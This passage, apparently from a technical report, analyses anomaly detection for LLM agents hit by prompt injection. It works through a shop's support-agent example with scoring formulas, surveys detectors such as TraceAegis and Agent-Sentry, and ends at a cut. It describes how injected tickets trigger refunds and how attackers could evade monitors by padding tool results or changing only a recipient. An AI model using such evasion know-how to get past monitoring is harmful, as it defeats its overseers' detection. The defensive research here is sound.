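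On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's reproducible mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs' reproducible modes had mismatches in all four kinds of test, and vLLM failed all 90 comparisons that split the prompt differently. A mismatch in the scores may leave the text unchanged, but it means that the mode cannot guarantee identical text. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee covers a fixed model and configuration on one graphics chip, and does not extend to a different chip or compiler version.

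Reproducible inference is also slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs vLLM-style reproducible routines, throughput for the whole batch falls by 56%. It suggests this may be why companies have mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. By September the slowdown had shrunk somewhat. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes, but still more slowly than the default modes.

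### Tools, context and silent updates

An agent with reproducible inference would still receive different input for the same customer message, because tool results vary between runs. The order database may show a parcel as "dispatched" at 10:00 and "delivered" at 10:05. A lookup may time out, or a memory feature may add notes from an earlier conversation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool output can send an agent down different paths even when the choice of tokens is deterministic.

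Providers can also replace a model or its serving software without notice, and the shop can edit its own instructions. Hydari and Iqbal list such updates among the causes of changed behaviour but do not measure them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same openly available model has performed differently across providers. In its own test of OpenAI's service, with fixed seeds and thousands of completions, outputs diverged at only a few token positions.

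An update causes drift if it changes the probabilities of an agent's traces for the same input. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise model. The comparison is easier when outputs normally vary little, because any remaining difference probably comes from the switch.

### Running the same task many times

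Differences in what an agent does matter more for detection than differences in wording. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agent had tools to search, retrieve a document and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question 10 times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. A smaller test compared temperatures on 20 of the questions. The table gives the average number of distinct action sequences per question.

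| Model | 10 runs at 0.7, 200 questions | 5 runs at 0.7, 20 questions | 5 runs at zero, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Temperature zero removed the variation in actions for two of the models, but the tasks were short, averaging four or five steps. Mehta also had the models repair bugs in real software at temperature 0.5, where the average run lasted from about 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. The standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 18% of the mean for Claude to 69% for Llama.

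Settings can change how much runs vary without anyone intending it. At temperature 0.7, Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta set a second sampling parameter. A baseline built before that change would have been far too narrow afterwards.

*LEAP* (2026) shows that longer decisions are sensitive to rounding. The standard version of an agent made identical decisions on every task across repeated runs. With a faster method, in which the agent works from drafted proposals, small numerical differences changed at least one decision on most of the tool-using tasks. Success rose in 8 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 3, with no clear overall improvement or decline.

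Overall success rates can be stable even when individual traces are not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts at software repairs, with 10 full repeats of each experiment. One agent solved 31.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. If every task had an independent 31.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The lower figure suggests that, for many tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any configuration, and one model's variation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

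*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found similar stability over three full repeats, with standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But results on particular tasks can differ widely between runs even when the average is steady. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one task had very different outcomes, and scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications.

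Consistent behaviour is more often correct, but not always. In Mehta's study, models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they used at most two action sequences, and 41–65% when they used four or more. But on 5.5–10% of questions, depending on the model, they were consistent and wrong.

### Why a new trace is weak evidence

Suppose a more complicated job takes the support agent ten steps, with three equally likely choices at each, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible traces. After a day of 10,000 sessions, the records would contain only about 9,200 of them, so the next harmless session would have an 84% chance of following an unrecorded trace. A detector that flagged every trace missing from that day's records would flag about 8,400 sessions the next day. With a month of records, it would still flag about 62 harmless sessions a day, six times the number of attacks.

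Real agents favour some choices over others, which makes new traces less common, but most alerts can still be false. Suppose one choice at each step has a probability of 90% and the other two have 5% each. The most common trace accounts for 35% of sessions. After one day of records, about 4.4% of the next day's harmless sessions, or 440, would still follow a new trace. Even if all 10 attacks also followed new traces and triggered alerts, only about 2% of the alerts would be correct. With 20 steps instead of 10, there would be almost 3.5 billion possible traces.

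A familiar trace from the same agent is weak evidence that a run was safe, because an injection that steals money can produce exactly the same four tool calls as the kettle refund.

### What stays stable

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separately measures which tools an agent calls, the inputs it gives them and its final response. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks 10 times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so the differences between runs came from the models and the services running them.

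To compare two sequences of tools, Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If the support agent looks up an order twice in one session and once in another, the traces have five and four calls and differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The average similarity across the study was 0.87. The final texts were identical less than 5% of the time.

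The arguments, meaning the values an agent passes to a tool, were less consistent. Yagubyan measured the overlap between two calls by dividing the number of values they shared by the number of distinct values across both. The overlap averaged 0.69 overall, 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones. Variation in the arguments did not predict whether the agent completed the task, so Yagubyan calls it benign.

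That conclusion may hold for task success, but it would be dangerous for security. Two harmless emails to the same customer with different subjects and bodies share one value out of five, a similarity of 0.2. If an injection changes only an email's recipient, the hijacked email shares two values out of four with the original, a similarity of 0.5. The measure therefore rates the hijacked email as more normal than a harmless one with different wording. Yagubyan did not measure the consistency of destinations separately, which is the figure a defender would most want.

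The order of actions can also vary more than their frequency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. If one session issues a refund before sending an email and another does the reverse, the frequencies match but the sequences differ. In the ten-step example, ignoring the order reduces 59,049 traces to 66 sets of counts, if the same three actions are available at every step. A detector can learn the 66 sets of counts much faster, but it will miss an attack that only changes the order, such as issuing a refund before the lookup.

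Totals are steadier still, but they reveal drift better than they reveal single attacks. If 30% of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions independently end in a refund, the daily total will average 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 46. A jump to 3,500 would stand out, but ten stolen refunds would be too few to distinguish from normal variation.

The data the agent looks up and the destinations it writes to can be more useful because they relate clearly to each ticket. The agent may apologise for a broken kettle in thousands of ways, but it should normally look up that customer's order and write to that customer's address. A detector that compares the recipient with the ticket can ignore differences in wording and repeated lookups, but it needs records of the tools' arguments as well as their names.

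### A reproducible agent still meets new text

An ordinary program that prints invoices is deterministic if it always prints the same invoice for the same order. But customers place different orders every day, so someone who sees only the invoices may find them as hard to predict as an agent's emails. With a record of the orders, they could predict each invoice.

Whether a system is non-deterministic depends on what is included in its input. A model's sampling is deterministic if the input includes the seed, and a server's output is deterministic if the input includes everyone else's requests. For a defender, it makes sense to count as input only what the company records and could feed in again. The effects of any other inputs will look like variation in the telemetry.

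Now suppose the shop makes its agent fully reproducible and records every tool result. The same ticket, with the same surrounding data, would then always lead to the same trace. An engineer investigating a suspicious session could replay it with one sentence removed from the ticket and see whether the refund still happened. The shop could also detect some silent updates by regularly running a fixed test ticket. If the agent's response changed, something in the system must have changed, but an update that didn't affect that response would go unnoticed.

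Reproducible inference would not, however, remove most of the variation in the shop's telemetry, because customers rarely send identical tickets and a reworded prompt is a new input. When Nicholson reworded prompts slightly at temperature zero, the ratio of distinct answers for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.24 to 0.57.

An attacker can exploit variation between runs by resending the same injection. One that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Resending a failed ticket to a reproducible agent achieves nothing unless the surrounding data have changed, so the attacker has to reword it. But wording that works once will keep working under the same conditions, and an attacker with a copy of the system could find such wording before sending any tickets.

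Reproducible inference would let the shop find out afterwards which sentence caused a theft, but a detector would still have to judge the agent's response to a ticket nobody had seen before.

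## Behavioural baselines: describing normal as a distribution

In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues published *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, which borrowed from immunology the idea that a body can recognise foreign cells because it can recognise its own. They applied this idea to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They recorded the calls that the mail program sendmail made during ordinary use, slid a short window along the list, and stored which calls followed which, and at what distance. In new runs, they counted the combinations that were not in the store. Several known attacks on sendmail produced far more of these than ordinary use did.

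The method needed no description of any attack. It worked because sendmail's code allows only a limited number of sequences, so few new ones appear after enough ordinary runs. An agent's tool calls have no order fixed by code in this way. Forrest's group also ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file the program opened, but an attack on an agent may change only an argument.

### Unit, features and learning period

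Let *φ*(*τ*) be the features that a detector extracts from a trace *τ*, and let *c* be the group of sessions the trace belongs to. A baseline is an estimate, from past sessions, of the probability *P*(*φ*(*τ*) | *c*). A natural anomaly score is −log *P*, which rises as the behaviour becomes less probable. What counts as normal depends on which group, features and past sessions are chosen.

A baseline can cover one running copy of an agent, all agents with the same job, or a single workflow, meaning one kind of task. About 30% of the support agent's sessions contain a refund. Suppose the share is 80% for tickets about damaged goods and one in 1,000 for questions about delivery dates. A refund on a delivery question would look ordinary under the whole agent's baseline but very unusual under that workflow's. However, a narrower group has fewer sessions to learn from. Software also has to sort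 tickets into groups using text that an attacker may have written, so a thief could make a refund look normal by claiming that the kettle arrived broken.

Every feature also leaves some attacks invisible:

| Feature | Example for the support agent | An attack that may not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | Share of calls that are refunds | One refund on the wrong order |
| Order of calls | Refund straight after reading the ticket | A theft that looks up the order first |
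| Data touched | Number of customers whose orders the agent opens | An undeserved refund to the ticket's author |
| Destinations | Whether an email goes to the address on the order | The same undeserved refund |
| Timing | Seconds between calls, hour of the day | A changed recipient |
| Meaning of text | Similarity of an email to earlier ones | A changed recipient in a standard email |

A learning period of one day gives the shop 10,000 sessions but misses weekends and the Christmas rush. A year would cover both, but would also include sessions from several versions of the agent that no longer run. The learning data will also contain attacks unless somebody finds and removes them. If all ten daily attacks took the same shortcut, the baseline would record that shortcut as agent behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of sessions. An attacker can also corrupt a baseline on purpose, which is one reason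 to combine it with fixed rules.

### Transition probabilities

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates detectors that learn their criteria from earlier runs from those that apply regularities specified in advance. The simplest way to learn from earlier runs is to count how often one action follows another. In the invented figures below, every session starts with reading the ticket, and each row gives the probabilities of the support agent's next action. As in the earlier examples, about 30% of sessions include a refund and about 5% include a repeated lookup.

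| After this action | Look up order | Issue refund | Send email | End session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Look up order | 0.030 | 0.290 | 0.670 | 0.010 |
| Issue refund | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.950 | 0.040 |
| Send email | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.920 |

For a trace with *n* transitions, the average negative log-probability is

score(*τ*) = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(*aᵢ*₊₁ | *aᵢ*).

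In the kettle session, the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, issues the refund, sends an email and stops. The four probabilities are 0.900, 0.290, 0.950 and 0.920, so the score is (0.105 + 1.238 + 0.051 + 0.083)/4 = 0.37. In a hijacked session, a question about a late parcel contains a hidden instruction to refund two orders immediately. The agent reads the ticket, issues two refunds, sends an email and stops. The probabilities are 0.002, 0.005, 0.950 and 0.920, so the score is (6.215 + 5.298 + 0.051 + 0.083)/4 = 2.91. Under this baseline, about 23% of sessions follow the kettle trace, and about one in 114,000 follows the hijacked one.

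A harmless session in which the agent looks up the order twice and then answers by email scores 1.02, so a threshold can separate it from the hijacked session. However, averaging can hide an attack in a long session. If one jump from ticket to refund occurs among 39 transitions that average 0.37, the whole session scores only 0.52, less than the harmless repeated lookup. A detector can instead score each session by its least probable transition, but then long harmless sessions raise more alerts because they have more chances to include a rare transition.

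A transition that never occurred in the learning period has an estimated probability of zero, which gives an infinite score. A common remedy is to add one to every count. If there were four possible next actions and the agent had never gone straight from ticket to refund in 10,000 sessions, the estimated probability of that transition would be 1/10,004, and the step would add 9.2 to the sum.

Each probability in the table also depends only on the action immediately before, so a refund after an email has a 3% probability whether or not the agent has looked up the order. Longer windows, like those that Forrest's group used, would preserve that information but need much more data, because four actions can form 16 pairs but 1,024 sequences of five. A theft that uses the same four calls as the kettle refund, but with different arguments, still scores 0.37 because the table doesn't account for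 arguments.

### Embeddings of arguments and results

One way to include arguments is with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The shop could embed last month's emails, average the lists into a vector *μ*, and measure how far a new email's vector *x* points in a different direction:

distance = 1 − (*x* · *μ*)/(‖*x*‖ ‖*μ*‖).

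Since ordinary emails cover several subjects, a new email's distance to the nearest earlier email may work better than its distance to the average. Both distances would probably be large for an email about kettle rhymes, but they would be small for a standard refund confirmation sent to a thief, since only the address differs from a legitimate one.

The best evidence for using content comes from classifiers that are not strictly baselines, because they learn from labelled attacks as well as harmless sessions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested several on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that received only tool names, a hash of the arguments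 and the length of each response reached 0.64. The same kind of classifier reached 0.92 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. A simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975, catching 92.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.1%.

The embedding-based classifier did much worse when the attacker had altered only the tool's inputs, catching 37% of 57 sessions, compared with 87% when both inputs and responses had changed. Zavrak explains that a different file path or identifier may move the embedding no further than normal variation does. On ATBench, another benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.78.

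Zavrak also tried pre-training a model on harmless sessions before showing it labelled attacks, which is closer to how a baseline learns. This gave no reliable advantage, even when labels were scarce. The RAS-Eval scores may be too high because eight models produced the harmless sessions but only one produced the attacked ones, so a classifier that reads text could partly be recognising that model's style rather than the attacks. Zavrak ruled this out for the classifier that used no text, but not for the ones that did.

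### Graphs of where arguments came from

Provenance graphs connect each argument value in a tool call to the place where the agent got it. When a ticket asks the support agent to send a refund confirmation, the email address could come from the order database or from the ticket, where anyone can write anything. If the address came from the database in nearly all past sessions, an address from the ticket is an anomaly even if the email reads normally.

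*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this principle. The agent reports the source of every argument in extra fields, which software removes before the tool runs. The system turns these reports into a graph and computes 17 features for each proposed action, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the tools that ran earlier. As a check on the agent's reports, one feature records whether an argument's value appears in untrusted text. A classifier trained on harmless and attacked runs then estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. For probabilities in between, it consults a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier harmless runs, and passes any action still undecided to a language model.

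The test used seven simulated agents for jobs such as banking, travel and shopping. Since existing benchmarks had only a handful of tasks for each agent, a language model generated 757 more, with 3,734 rewordings. These tasks produced 3,299 harmless traces and 2,081 traces of successful attacks. The system allowed 96.4% of the harmless traces and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and the classifier made 96.1% of the decisions by itself. Results were poorer for the shopping and GitHub agents, which legitimately take many values from untrusted pages. On the human-written tasks from the original benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

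Provenance suits prompt injection because an attacker can reword an instruction but cannot easily change where the resulting address came from. However, it does not help with a refund whose order number would come from the ticket anyway. Sequeira and colleagues limit their claim to agents with a specific use and exclude general-purpose assistants.

### TraceAegis: learning the workflow

A baseline can also consist of learned workflow constraints, which are rules about what normally has to happen before an action and under what conditions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned such constraints from the tool calls that pass through a gateway, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of its simulated agents recommends hospital departments to patients. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks for a recommendation, and then retrieves a checklist from each suggested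 department.

TraceAegis sorts tools into levels by how early they appear in harmless traces. For example, orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because either can come first when a patient has both ankle pain and psychological discomfort. It then splits each trace into paths that contain one tool from each level, so a visit to two departments becomes two paths. A language model summarises the conditions for each path, such as knee or arm pain leading to orthopaedics. To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and looks for paths that have not appeared before. If it finds none, a language model compares the new conditions with the learned ones.

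The other simulated agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained malicious sequences that did not occur in the harmless data, such as searches for sensitive files. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. As a baseline, five language models judged the traces without TraceAegis. Each cell in the table below gives a model's result alone, then with TraceAegis. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, assuming 300 harmless test traces per agent, which is consistent with the published accuracy.

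| Model | Clinic: attacks and errors detected | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: attacks and errors detected | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% → 93% | 52% → 36% | 35% → 71% | 1% → 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78% → 97% | 2% → 8% | 49% → 93% | 2% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% → 94% | 16% → 16% | 39% → 86% | 5% → 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% → 97% | 12% → 9% | 75% → 93% | 3% → 12% |
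| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% → 96% | 5% → 3% | 76% → 93% | 4% → 7% |

TraceAegis raised the detection rate for every model and both agents, often by a lot. For purchasing, however, false alarms rose with four of the five models. Liu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which improved in every case. F1 combines precision and detection rate, so it doesn't show the rise in false alarms separately. Even the best clinic result had 3.3% false positives, a rate that would flag about 330 harmless sessions a day at the shop.

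Removing the levels lowered the clinic F1 score from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS. Removing the learned conditions lowered it to about 0.9 with either model. In purchasing, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught all 150 malicious sequences but missed 20 of the 150 wrong assignments, where the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used in production to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers staged attacks in a sandbox. In one, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before, rather than after, checking the code at run time. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences. The paper calls this 94.3% "accuracy", but it is a detection rate, and the paper gives no matching false-alarm rate.

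The method suits the clinic and purchasing agents, which follow set procedures, but not the support agent. In about a tenth of its sessions, the support agent replies by email directly after reading the ticket. Under the published algorithm, those sessions would raise lookups and refunds to the same level as emails, because a tool's level depends on its earliest position. The structural check would then treat a lookup and a refund as interchangeable, so it would miss a refund made without a lookup. The comparison of conditions might still catch it, but the learned order would be permanently lost, because TraceAegis never removes a relationship once it has learned one.

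### New tools and other people's data

A company that buys a trained detector will run it on tools and tasks that differ from the training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They used labelled attacks to train several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic traces from five fields, including email and banking. A neural network that read the sequence of tools reached an AUROC of 0.936 on other traces from the same collection.

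Abbasi and colleagues then hid tool names from the detectors to imitate the arrival of new tools. With every name hidden, the network's AUROC dropped to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector, which used only general features such as the length of the trace and the number of different tools, stayed at 0.830 because it had never used the names. With half the names hidden, it performed about as well as a detector that used both kinds of feature. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the network's false-positive rate between 5% and 7% and raised its AUROC with every name hidden to 0.794.

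The detectors did worse when moved to another benchmark. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance, on recorded runs from AgentDojo, whose agents work with email, travel, banking and Slack. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo itself, so they could learn the task, but what they learned from AgentDrift did not transfer. A language model that compared each action with the user's request did transfer, without training on either benchmark.

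Some cues the detectors learned had little to do with hijacking. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training traces but in 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless run, so a search for those phrases alone scored 0.998. Those phrases are a signature that an attacker can reword. Another cue was the length of tool results, which the attacker partly writes. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result, the sequence network's detection rate fell from 68% to zero. They did not check whether agents would still obey the padded injections.

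Studies disagree about how much detectors memorise tasks. In Zavrak's experiment, the classifier without text scored 0.90 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.64 when they did not. Abbasi and colleagues found no such drop for a detector that counted tools, probably because all tasks within each field of AgentDrift use the same tools. This suggests that a new task is less of a problem for a company than a new tool.

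Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks or simulated agents. The company test of TraceAegis used logs from a deployed agent, but employees staged the attacks. None of these experiments measures how often a detector catches real attackers, or how many false alarms it raises over months of ordinary work. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that six had no test on a second benchmark or source. Some detectors also look for mistakes rather than attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) fine-tunes a small language model to find the step at which an agent goes wrong, so that software can stop the agent before its next step. Its anomalies are mistakes such as endless loops and made-up parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect attackers who want the agent to work smoothly.

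### AEBA, a proposed format for agent events

Companies can compare baselines only if their systems record agents' actions in a similar way. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for these records, modelled on the user and entity behaviour analytics that companies already apply to accounts and devices. Each event records one action, with the agent, the system running it, the time, the type of action and details such as the tool's arguments. It also includes a sequence number and a hash of the agent's previous event, so deleting an event leaves a visible gap. A digital signature lets the recipient check who issued the event and that nobody has altered it.

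The draft calls for each agent to have a rolling baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a 90-day reference baseline. A large gap between the two is a warning that behaviour is shifting. The minimum baseline covers the rate and types of events, the variety of tools, the cost of each task, the concentration of payments among recipients and, where relevant, the working hours. AEBA also defines peer groups, which are sets of agents that share a purpose and whose membership a recognised authority has signed. It requires a signed event whenever someone deploys new code, changes the model or updates a dependency, so that an analyst can tell a planned change from an unexplained one.

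In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40, 95% of them through Stripe, and produces eight events a minute. An injection makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a different payment system, with 15 events in 30 seconds. The rate, recipient and payment system all deviate from the baseline, so the software raises an alert and recommends suspending the agent. The example is invented, and almost any detector would catch an attack this obvious. A person would notice the payment amount first, but it isn't part of the minimum baseline, so a company would have to add it.

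The scoring rule is also flawed because it caps every score at 1.0, which represents the largest deviation observed during the baseline period. A theft far stranger than anything in the records would therefore get the same score as the strangest harmless event. Each implementer also chooses the weights, so a score of 0.8 from one product may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

AEBA is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Sharif posted the first version on 15 April 2026. The IETF's records then listed no publication stream or intended status. The revised version of 26 August has the intended status "Informational" and expires on 27 February 2027. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The draft contains no experiments and does not yet define the exact format for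 the baseline records that companies are supposed to exchange.

### The argument that agents cannot be baselined

A sceptic could accept that baselines work for sendmail and still reject them for agents, for the following reasons:

1. A baseline needs many observations of the same system.
2. A copy of an agent may exist for only a few minutes, until it finishes its task.
3. An agent varies from run to run, so each observation reveals little about the next.
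4. Companies and model providers often change agents, which makes old observations out of date.
5. Therefore, by the time there is enough data for a baseline, the system it describes no longer exists.

A baseline needs a lot of data to show that a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour has not occurred in *n* independent harmless sessions, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 50 sessions, an unobserved behaviour could still occur in up to 6% of harmless sessions, so its first appearance is very weak evidence of an attack. After 10,000 sessions, the limit is 0.03%.

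The short life of each copy matters less, because a baseline can describe a role instead of a copy. The shop may start a new copy for every ticket, but all copies have the same instructions, tools and model, and together they provide 10,000 sessions a day. A peer group extends this to similar agents in other departments or companies. Pooling works only to the extent that the members are alike. If half of them issue refunds and half only answer questions, a refund looks moderately common for all of them. Peers also fail as a comparison when something affects them all at once, such as a faulty model update or a poisoned document that every copy reads, because each agent still looks like its neighbours.

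Variation is a problem for baselines of whole traces or exact wording, but much less so for coarser features, such as whether an email went to the address on the order. However, coarser features miss attacks that leave them unchanged. A detector that checks only the address will miss an email that sends the right customer someone else's order history. The shop therefore has to choose features based on the harm it wants to prevent, which takes some knowledge of possible attacks, although not of their wording.

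Frequent updates are the most serious difficulty. If repeated lookups jump from 5% to 30% of sessions on a Monday, a signed deployment record from Sunday night may explain the change, and the shop can start a new baseline. Without a record, the jump deserves an investigation. But a signature shows only that somebody with the right key approved the change. The Binance attackers deployed their container with a genuine token, and a system that automatically signs every deployment might well have signed theirs. The shop also has no deployment to record when a model provider updates its service without notice.

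After each legitimate update, the new baseline also has too little data at first. The support agent needs about a day to collect 10,000 sessions. A smaller shop with 200 sessions a day and weekly updates collects only 1,400 for each version. Even a behaviour absent from all 1,400 could occur in up to 0.2% of harmless sessions, twice the share of sessions under attack in the support-agent example. To get a provisional baseline, the shop could run the new version on old tickets with simulated tools before releasing it. It could also keep the old baseline for features that shouldn't change with the model, such as whether refunds go to the original payment card.

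So the sceptic's conclusion is too strong for an agent that does one job many times a day, but it is much more convincing for an open-ended agent, such as an assistant that an employee can ask for anything from booking a flight to deleting old customer records. Users keep giving such an agent new tasks, and people connect it to new tools. The sequence network that Abbasi and colleagues tested started flagging most harmless sessions after such changes. Comparing the assistant with a peer group doesn't help much, since two copies of it may have nothing in common except the model.

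Coarser features are also unreliable. An assistant may delete 5,000 records for the first time because an employee asked it to or because it followed an instruction hidden in a document, and the tool calls can be identical in both cases. A baseline could still cover narrower facts about the assistant, such as which servers it contacts and which credentials it uses, but a detector would have to read the request to judge the deletion.

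## Anomaly, alarm and attack: the statistics of the decision

A baseline gives each session a score, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether the shop is under attack. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline. An alarm is a decision to raise an alert, which software makes when the score exceeds a threshold that somebody chose. An attack is a cause, a person or program trying to make the system do something its owner would forbid. Any of the three can occur without the other two.

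Suppose a hotel buys twelve kettles in twelve separate orders, finds that they are all faulty, and complains about them in one ticket. The agent looks up and refunds each order in turn, then sends one email. Under the support agent's transition table, this session scores 2.82, because the agent hardly ever looks up another order after a refund. The hijacked session with two hidden refunds scored barely higher, at 2.91. If a thief tricks the agent into refunding an intact kettle through the usual four tool calls, that session scores only 0.37. A threshold of 2.5 would flag the hotel and miss the thief, and no threshold on this score would flag the thief without also flagging the hotel.

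Benchmarks have begun to include such cases. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) describes the collection on which Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors. It includes 1,500 traces in which the agent resisted an injection and another 1,500 in which legitimate content resembles an attack. The language model that screened the data misclassified look-alikes as attacks. An alert on a resisted injection can be counted as a true positive because the input was malicious, or as a false positive because the agent was not compromised. Before comparing two false-positive rates, a buyer needs to know how each vendor counted these sessions.

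### The base rate

The base rate is the share of sessions that contain an attack. When it is low, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this with an imaginary office of a few dozen workstations that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real.

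On a day when attacks on the support agent are rarer than in the earlier examples, 5 in 10,000 sessions might be attacked. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would then raise an average of 4.75 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 4.5%. Catching all five attacks would raise the precision only to 4.8%. Reaching 50% precision with the 95% detection rate would require a false-positive rate of 4.75/9,995, or about 0.05%.

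The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds of an attack after an alert = odds before the alert × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

The odds of an attack before the alert are 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. The ratio on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is 95. An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, but this raises them to only about 1 to 21. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 1,999.

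Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate one false alarm for every real one, but thought the true tolerance was probably lower. Nobody had run experiments on intrusion detection staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson could compare had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the imaginary office.

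Recent detectors for agents have the same difficulty. *DriftNet* (2026) tested a neural network on 1,722 synthetic traces and reported 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms. Many of the traces were attacks, so the false-alarm rate on harmless traces was higher than 14 in 1,722, or 0.8%. Even 0.8% is about 17 times the rate the shop needs for 50% precision. Lowering the threshold would have caught few of the missed attacks, because the network gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12.

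A false-positive rate also depends on what the detector counts. If it checks each tool call separately, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per call, it will raise an alert in about 3.9% of harmless sessions with four calls and 33% of those with 40. Two products with an advertised rate of 1% could therefore give the shop's analysts very different workloads.

### Thresholds

Raising the threshold normally reduces both false alarms and detections. Suppose one setting catches 80% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a stricter one catches 40% with a rate of 0.01%. On the quiet day, the first setting raises about 14 alerts, of which 4 are real attacks. The second raises 3, of which 2 are real, but it misses three of the five attacks. The better setting depends on how much a missed theft costs and what happens to a customer whose session raises an alert.

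The shop could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies based on waiting times. Suppose the shop waits for a second alert on the same customer account, and the two alerts are independent given whether the customer is an attacker. The likelihood ratio becomes 95 × 95 = 9,025, which raises the chance of an attack from 4.5% after one alert to 82% after two. But by then the attacker may already have received the first refund.

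### Sommer and Paxson's objections

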